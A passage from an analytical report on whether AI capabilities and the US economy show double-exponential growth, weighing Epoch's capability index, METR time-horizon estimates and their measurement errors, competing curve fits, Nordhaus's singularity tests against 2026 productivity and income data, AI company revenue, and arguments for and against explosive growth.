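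WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not targeted this setting. The acceleration may therefore be confined to the kinds of tasks companies train for. Alternatively, the analysis may have missed a real change in WeirdML, because the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

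Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions whether it ran the test on record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three companies, or either of two kinds of daily series.

### The capability index after the break

The ECI has risen fairly steadily since it accelerated in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Using data up to the start of September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The two periods overlap, but a large acceleration in 2026 would have raised the second estimate.

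The scores of individual models fit that pattern. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. If the growth rate had been doubling every two years, a pace of 15 points a year in early 2025 would have risen to about 21 points a year by early 2026.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the next record, a score of 174 by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was well above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The record had risen seven points in about two months, a gain that would normally take six. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose about 19 points a year, close to what the accelerating curve predicts. A single release can therefore change which curve seems to fit, and this one may be a jump after which the index continues at its old slope.

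Anthropic's version of the index provides stronger evidence of a second acceleration. According to The Indian Express, METR's 1.9-fold speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from this index. Infobae reports that METR's baseline was the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Nearly all of that period falls after the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024.

The pace may therefore have risen twice, 18 months apart, by about 90% each time. A third rise of similar size around the spring of 2027 would be much better evidence for a double exponential than the first two.

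The two rises don't yet form a single series, because the first covers the leading models of all companies and the second covers only Anthropic's. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals. Catching up will explain less of any future acceleration, because Anthropic now holds the record.

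### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon also accelerated around 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), an early version of the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates gave a doubling time of 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days using data since 2023, and 89 days using data since 2024.

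Each later period is part of the earlier ones, so the three figures don't establish that the doubling time kept shrinking. A single speedup in 2024 would produce the same order, because each later starting date removes more of the slow years from the average.

A selection of METR's estimates shows how far the horizon has risen:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
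| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from a new version of the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, from a suite that includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days).

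If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every 3.2 months from then until Opus 4.6, and every four months from Opus 4.6 to Astra. The doubling time fell and then rose slightly, which doesn't show continued acceleration. The small rise isn't evidence of a slowdown either, because the tasks changed along the way and the recent estimates are rough.

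### Why long horizons are unreliable

METR warned in May 2026 that its suite at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite had about 230 tasks, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When few tasks are too hard for a model, the answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

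In a March review of its methods, METR showed that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

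The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The model had done especially well on a few public research-engineering tasks, which was enough to change the result because the suite is small.

The human times are another source of error. METR found that 80% of its estimates for tasks without timed attempts were within a factor of four of the true length. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements are likely to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimates. A rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks.

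Most of these corrections reduce the horizons of recent models and barely affect older ones, so the uncorrected figures exaggerate the acceleration. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released just under a year apart, gives an idea of how much:

| Horizon assumed for Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's main estimate) | 3.2 months |
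| 7 hours 38 minutes (corrected for errors in task length) | 3.9 months |
| 5 hours 20 minutes (corrected, private tasks only) | 4.7 months |

Even the lowest estimate implies faster growth than the seven-month trend, so measurement error could explain a good part of the acceleration but probably not all of it. METR is unsure of the correction for task length and couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

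### Different curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* examined the shape of the trend with a Bayesian reanalysis, which starts from assumed ranges for the unknown quantities and updates them with the data. It used item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

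Its four curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
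| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the data didn't support that. The saturating curve still fitted as well as the others, so the reanalysis couldn't rule out a plateau.

The main analysis used only the more recent models in METR's series. When the author added older ones, the data showed a kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly, which supports a trend break in 2024. The four curves do not establish whether growth has been steady or accelerating since then.

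Later results slightly favour the accelerating curves. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. If the horizon had then doubled every 4.3 months, it would have reached about 22 hours when Astra came out. Astra's reported horizon of a work week is nearly twice that. However, the difference is no larger than the typical error in a single estimate, and METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

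Horizons at 80% success are even less certain. For Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis's estimate was about five minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. These disagreements matter less for the growth rate, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. In the reanalysis, using the stricter definition of 80% success delayed the 125-year horizon by only 10 to 20 months.

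### The S-curve that predicted a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve rose fastest at its midpoint, 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison was uneven because Ge, Bastani and Bastani minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. With the first approach, missing GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by a factor of five adds almost nothing to the total error, and the last few models largely determine the curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge this and note that they scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

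An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its midpoint value, so we can test it against later models. GPT-5 came out two months after the June midpoint and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original data. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its midpoint value was lower than that, so its ceiling is below about 4.6 hours. On METR's larger suite, GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours, which would put the ceiling at about seven hours.

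Opus 4.5 had slightly exceeded the lower ceiling before the paper appeared in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is above both ceilings but too uncertain to be conclusive. The estimates for Mythos Preview and Astra are conclusive, because their horizons are too long for errors of the usual size to bring them under seven hours.

In the paper's second model, a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The model places the midpoint of the curve in November 2024 for basic ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. Its predicted horizons nearly match those from a seven-month doubling time until July 2026, then level off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original figure would have given a horizon of just under seven hours by that July, but actual horizons were already longer that spring.

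These failures are stronger evidence against the two fitted curves than against the idea behind them. METR objects to fitting S-curves while growth is still exponential because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Nobody can yet infer a ceiling, low or high, from the data.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani presented their work as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast. They also proved that when the S-curves of several techniques have evenly spaced midpoints and are multiplied together, the product keeps growing until the last curve levels off, but its percentage growth rate falls as each technique runs out. Continued exponential growth would then need new breakthroughs to keep arriving, and double-exponential growth would need them to arrive faster or be more powerful each time.

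### Must the horizon eventually become infinite?

Some forecasters believe the horizon must eventually grow superexponentially, whatever the recent data show. An AI system that could match skilled people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to push its success rate below 50%. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system could exist.

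The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has used this argument to support the superexponential curve in its forecasts. The argument matters to the group because, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, it considers METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The argument doesn't establish when the acceleration would start, so the horizon could double steadily until it reached decades and only then shoot up. It also simply assumes that AI will match people on tasks of every length. If a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is exp(−rt), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/r hours. Halving r every four months would then double the horizon every four months forever, without any acceleration.

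An AI that matches skilled people perfectly could still have a finite time horizon. METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it. If only 40% of skilled people can finish a certain kind of year-long project, an AI that equals them will also succeed 40% of the time, so its 50% horizon will be shorter than a year.

A METR researcher gives a more practical reason to expect acceleration on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. An AI that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to handle projects of any size, with some copies managing the work and others carrying it out.

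This depends on how reliable the AI is. If a project has ten pieces and the AI has a 50% chance of completing each, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 99% per piece, it will succeed about 90% of the time. The AI can be less reliable on its first try if it can tell good work from bad and redo the pieces it got wrong. The researcher also doubts that people or machines can divide every project cleanly, since planning a six-month project in enough detail might take two months.

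If the argument is right, horizons measured by the time one person needs should already be accelerating. The researcher wrote in February 2026 that this should begin "about now" and guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November results don't show this acceleration. The reported doubling time is close to earlier ones, and Astra's horizon is under 50 hours, though newer models may do better.

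### Progress on less tidy work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. AI agents also do much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work.

The November update added tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models had little ability at either task in late 2026, but not how fast that ability is rising, because there are no earlier results to compare them with.

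OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks rose between March and October 2026. It rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's type of curve to those four percentages gives a rough idea of the corresponding horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
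|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation assumes that tasks in each group are typically near the middle of the group's range, and finding the 80% horizon requires extrapolating well below two hours. Still, the calculation's October figure agrees with the 16 minutes Naam derives from OpenAI's data after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools. Naam calculates that estimates based on ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 times his figure. He reports that Google's agents had an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

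People can look at the same company and disagree about the pace of progress because the horizons in the two rows grew at different rates. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks, and their 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. They became only slightly more reliable on short tasks, so their 80% horizon barely moved. Success also depended on the kind of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. Seven months of data are too little to show whether either horizon's doubling time is shrinking.

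## Does economic output show any acceleration?

Economic output shows no sign of double-exponential growth. The US economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, and forecasters expect about the same for 2026. Productivity has grown somewhat faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but that could be a single small step up or noise. Revenue at the leading AI companies is growing several-fold a year, but it is too small to move the growth rate of a $30 trillion economy. None of this rules out a later acceleration, because output is probably one of the last places one would appear.

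### Nordhaus's six signs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what national statistics should look like if computers were about to make growth explode. In his model, labour and "information capital" produce output, and information capital improves by a fixed percentage every year. Whether growth explodes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs.

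When effective computing per worker doubles, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by a factor of 2^((σ−1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If σ is 1.25, the ratio rises by 15%. If σ is 0.8, it falls by 16%, and computers eventually become so cheap that further improvement adds little to output. If σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant and growth settles at a steady rate.

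When σ is above 1, capital eventually earns nearly all income, and the growth rate of output approaches

h − δ + s·c·exp(ht)

where h is the yearly improvement in computers, δ is wear and tear, s is the share of output that people invest, and c is a constant. The last term rises exponentially, as in Aghion and colleagues' Type I explosion, so output grows double-exponentially. With h at 10% a year, that term doubles about every seven years.

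Growth approaches that point slowly. With σ at 1.25, it takes about 70 years to become explosive in Nordhaus's simulation. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages also grow explosively, because output rises faster than labour's share of it falls.

Nordhaus derived six signs from the model and checked them against US data:

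| Sign of an approaching explosion | What Nordhaus found in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | No. It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly down |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Yes, by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | No. The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 |
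| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | No. It grew slightly more slowly than output |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Yes, but its share was still only about 10% in 2012 |
| Wage growth rises | No. It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive signs suggested it was distant. If capital's share kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

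In a revision of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) replaced the signs for capital prices and wages with a direct examination of σ and a check for measurement error. He found that σ for capital and labour as a whole was close to 1, and that the data couldn't show whether it was above or below 1. The final version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*.

In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson thought the tests set a good standard for future work, but noted that the model tested was far from the only possible model of a singularity. He also read the evidence on σ as more unfavourable, with the best estimates below 1.

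A bigger weakness is that the tests measure how well past computers replaced labour. A spreadsheet can't do most of an accountant's job, and an AI system that could would have a different σ. In Nordhaus's model, raising capital's share from 40% to 80% takes about 13 doublings of effective computing per worker if σ is 1.25, but about five if σ is 2. Extending the old trend linearly to 2100 assumes that σ won't change. The tests are therefore better at showing whether an acceleration has begun than at predicting when one will begin.

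### The same signs in 2026

US productivity growth has picked up a little. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. At the newer rate, output per hour would double in 32 years instead of 47.

This isn't yet a convincing trend break. If productivity growth in a typical year is about a percentage point away from its average, the gap between the two periods is only around 1.5 standard errors. The gap also depends on revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised the recent average from 2.0% to 2.2% because it had overestimated hours worked, not because it found any extra output.

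Productivity growth has slowed within the recent period, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and to 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hiring Lab (2026) described the economy in the spring as on a "steady, if unspectacular, growth path" after the productivity slump that followed the 2022 hiring surge. For a double exponential, average productivity growth would have to rise by a similar proportion again, to about 3.2% a year.

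Total output looks more dramatic if one picks a strong quarter. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports third-quarter growth of 4.3%, almost twice the second quarter's 2.2%. But the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.3% (ABA Banking Journal, *GDP increased 4.3% in Q3*, 2025), and growth fell to 2.5% by the first quarter of 2026. Growth for the whole of 2025 was 2.1%, and in September the Federal Reserve forecast 2.3% for 2026, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026).

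The latest growth estimate depends partly on how software prices are measured. Statisticians first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised it by 0.9 points, largely because they had revised a series of software prices. If software costs less than they had thought, the same spending buys more of it, so real output is higher. The productivity figures came out before this revision, so they will probably rise too, by a quarter of a point or slightly more for the year as a whole. A third estimate of output is due on 23 December.

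Of Nordhaus's six signs, capital's share of income now looks the most like an acceleration. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, after a record low of 54.1% in the first. That leaves 47% for everything else. At the pace Nordhaus measured for the business sector, this remaining share would reach 80% around 2105, but at its pace from the first quarter to the third, it would take only about 15 years. Two quarters are far too short a period for such a projection, and the share also includes items that have little to do with computers, such as rents and the income of self-employed people. Nordhaus couldn't say why capital's share had been rising.

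Wages are not growing explosively. Hourly pay rose only 1.0% faster than consumer prices over the latest year. Nordhaus instead compared pay with the prices of what businesses produce. Pay must have grown more slowly than productivity on that measure too, because labour's share of income has fallen.

Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 9.6% for software and 7.5% for research and development. These figures come from the first estimate for the quarter.

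A boom like this could make Nordhaus's projection for information capital obsolete. Between 1960 and 2012, the value of information capital grew about 1.6% a year faster than the value of other capital. At that rate, it would take more than 200 years for information capital to go from 10% of the capital stock to 80%. If the gap were 10% a year, it would take 36 years. But a sudden jump in spending on new equipment raises its share of the capital stock slowly, because businesses and households have built up that stock over decades.

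The boom also pushes up total capital relative to output, though a weak housing market pushes it down. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. AI hardware, one type of capital good, has recently become more expensive rather than cheaper because demand has exceeded supply.

This investment raises output before AI makes anyone more productive, because GDP counts spending on a data centre during construction. GDP subtracts imported chips, so the boost is smaller than the headline spending. The information industry, which includes software and data processing, contributed 0.52 percentage points of the second quarter's 2.2% growth, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Real estate and rentals contributed slightly more.

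### Fast-growing companies in a steady economy

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing much faster than any national statistic. It is usually reported as a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year. None of these figures is audited.

| Company | When | Annual run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company figure |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Statement by its finance chief |
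| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, reported by Axios |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, reported by Reuters |

Whether OpenAI's growth has sped up depends on which report is right. If the 2025 figure describes the end of that year, the August report implies that revenue was tripling each year, slightly slower than it grew from 2024 to 2025. The September report implies that it was growing more than fivefold a year. Revenue is unlikely to have risen by three-quarters in six weeks, so the two reports may use different definitions of revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, which means they roughly tripled in three months.

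New products often grow this fast without changing the pattern of growth in the whole economy. A new product starts from almost nothing, so its first million customers multiply its sales many times over. As it spreads, fewer potential customers remain. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is proportional to the share of the market that the product hasn't reached. If sales triple every year at first, they grow by 73% a year when the product has reached half its market and by 12% when it has reached nine-tenths. Railways, cars and smartphones all roughly followed this pattern, while total output per person in the richest countries kept growing at around 2% a year.

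The two companies' latest run rates add up to about $135 billion, or 0.45% of US output. If that total had tripled in a year, and every added dollar were additional US output, it would have raised growth by 0.3 percentage points. The true effect is smaller, because customers cut other spending to pay for AI, and much of the revenue pays for chips and data centres supplied by other companies.

This explanation won't hold for long, though. If the combined run rate kept tripling every year, it would pass a tenth of present US output in less than three years. So by 2029, either AI revenue growth will have slowed sharply or the effect on output should be easy to see.

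AI use among businesses is growing much more slowly than AI revenue. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The Census Bureau asked the same question throughout, so a change in wording can't explain the rise. At that pace, the share would double in a little over two years. If it followed an S-curve, half of all firms would use AI by about the end of 2029. Revenue is growing faster because existing customers are spending much more.

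### Why output may lag, or never follow

Firms take time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Nordhaus mentions that businesses needed years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. Signing up for an AI service takes minutes, but an insurer that wants AI to settle claims also has to rewrite its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Software, the industry where AI has gone furthest, shows that much of a speedup in production can fail to reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

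By Amdahl's law, if programmers write code 2.8 times as fast but release only 1.3 times as much software, writing code was roughly 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56%, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. The calculation is generous to AI in treating all the extra code as useful, but harsh in using a 180% increase in coding speed, which is the top of the range. The typical gap between coding and releases may therefore be smaller. The flat downloads are more worrying for anyone who expects economic output to follow, because software that nobody uses adds nothing to the economy.

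Some of AI's benefits may never enter GDP at all. A free chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday adds nothing to measured output, just as free maps and search engines added nothing. Nordhaus tried to estimate how much growth statisticians miss in this way. Consumers' spending on information technology was about 2.5% of output. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in those products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would underestimate total growth by 0.25 points. (His 2015 paper prints 0.025, a slip that makes the problem look ten times smaller.)

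He also valued the time people spend online for personal purposes. He assumed that 245 million adults each spend half an hour a day this way, and that each hour is worth $9 more to them than what they would otherwise be doing. Those assumptions imply about $400 billion a year, although the paper reports $135 billion. Even the higher figure, built up over 20 years, would add only about 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth.

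Free services therefore can't hide explosive economy-wide growth, but they could hide the first few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth. Gains from firms' use of AI are harder to miss, since they should show up in the output of the industries that use it. If a free AI tool helps an airline fly more passengers with the same planes, the airline's measured productivity rises.

The most lasting obstacle to accelerating growth is that tasks with slow productivity growth come to dominate an economy as other tasks get cheaper. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago. In an economy that spends half its money on goods whose productivity grows by 10% a year and half on services whose productivity never grows, total productivity grows by 5% a year at first. If people are reluctant to replace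 services with goods (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), spending shifts toward services as goods get cheaper. Total productivity growth then falls to 2.7% after 20 years and 1.2% after 40, even though the growth rate within each sector hasn't changed.

Nordhaus looked for the Baumol effect in up to 89 categories of US consumer spending, with data back to 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1 points a year. But information technology as a group gained share while its prices fell, so AI could escape the effect for a time. Even if consumers shifted all their spending to the fastest-improving products, though, total growth could only rise to the growth rate of those products. For growth to become explosive, computers would have to replace people in production.

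### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) makes the best-known case that digital technology will eventually accelerate economic growth. Davidson defines "explosive" growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace.

His argument starts from the old feedback loop between population and technology, which broke when families began having fewer children. Output still funds more machines and research, but it no longer leads to more workers.

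AI could repair the loop. In a standard model of production,

output = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. With α at 0.4, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%, so piling up machines brings diminishing returns. If machines can do everything that workers do, investment can double K and L together, and output doubles as well. Add the better technology that the extra researchers produce, and output more than doubles. Each round of investment is then more productive than the last, so the growth rate keeps rising.

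Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, added that an AI workforce could grow very quickly. If a $50,000 machine does work worth $50,000 a year after running costs, and its owner spends half of that on more machines, the workforce would grow by 50% a year. Human populations have rarely grown by more than a few per cent a year.

They also pointed out that automation could bring very fast growth without any feedback loop, if it happened quickly. If replacing people raised output tenfold in total, growth would average 26% a year over ten years, but less than 5% over fifty. This growth would be temporary, so even several years of explosive growth wouldn't show that output was on a double-exponential path.

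Sceptics can point to how little electricity, cars and computers changed the growth rate. Nordhaus gives a reason AI might be different. Cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it to none removes the limit on output per pilot. Earlier machines multiplied human work, and the argument for explosive growth applies only to machines that replace it.

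However, Nordhaus describes an argument by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people while machines take over the old ones. By the time AI can do all the jobs of 2026, people may be doing others, so replacement would still be incomplete. Nordhaus thinks the argument would fail against superintelligent machines, because they could automate new tasks faster than people invent them.

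Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed further objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Physical limits are hard to assess because the resources needed for a given output can fall greatly. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Steel and concrete production has had no comparable gain in efficiency, and an economy that doubled every two or three years would need a great deal of both materials.

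Regulation may be the more immediate obstacle. A country could ban AI doctors or new power plants for decades, although it would fall behind countries that allowed them.

The two sides disagree more about whether AI will ever do nearly all work, including physical work, than about the economics. The output figures for 2026 can't settle that question because AI is still far from doing that much work.

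### Jumps between steady modes

Hanson instead divides economic history into three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days.

Two past transitions are weak evidence for the size of a third. But Hanson's pattern affects how to interpret the data, because each new growth mode starts as a tiny sector inside a large, steady economy. If a sector that makes up 0.1% of output doubles every month while the rest stands still, total output grows by 0.1% in the first month, 0.8% in the fourth, and about a third in the tenth. National statistics would show nothing unusual until a few months before the new sector made up most of output.

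On this view, today's ordinary growth is weak evidence about whether a jump is near. AI revenue would grow rapidly at the start of a new growth mode, but so does the revenue of every successful product in its early days. Hanson's next mode would be a very large break in the growth trend, not a shift to double-exponential growth.

### Could interest rates give an earlier warning?

Long-term interest rates could provide a signal years before output accelerates, because they depend on what investors expect. But the signal is weak, because many other things also affect interest rates.

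People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow more. Both push interest rates up. In the simplest model,

real interest rate = impatience + γ · expected growth

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 3% if people expect 2% growth, and 11% if they expect 10%.

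Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. They argued that real interest rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, since there would be no point in saving. Because rates were low at the time, they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within about 30 years.

A modest probability of explosive growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-five chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and stay there. In the simple model, this raises the yield on a 30-year bond by only about one percentage point. Heavier government borrowing could do the same, and so could the AI investment boom, since companies are borrowing heavily to pay for data centres whether or not those speed up the economy.

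In theory, interest rates might not rise much. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that better technology must raise wages, interest rates or both, because otherwise producers' costs would stay below their prices, which competition prevents. He expected capital to be so plentiful that nearly all the gain would go to wages.

A sustained rise in yields on long-term inflation-protected government bonds that government borrowing couldn't explain would suggest that investors expect faster growth. It wouldn't show whether they expect the growth rate to rise once or to keep rising. High US mortgage rates in 2026 are not a useful signal, because they include compensation for inflation. Consumer prices rose 3.8% over the year to October, and the fighting with Iran has made energy more expensive.
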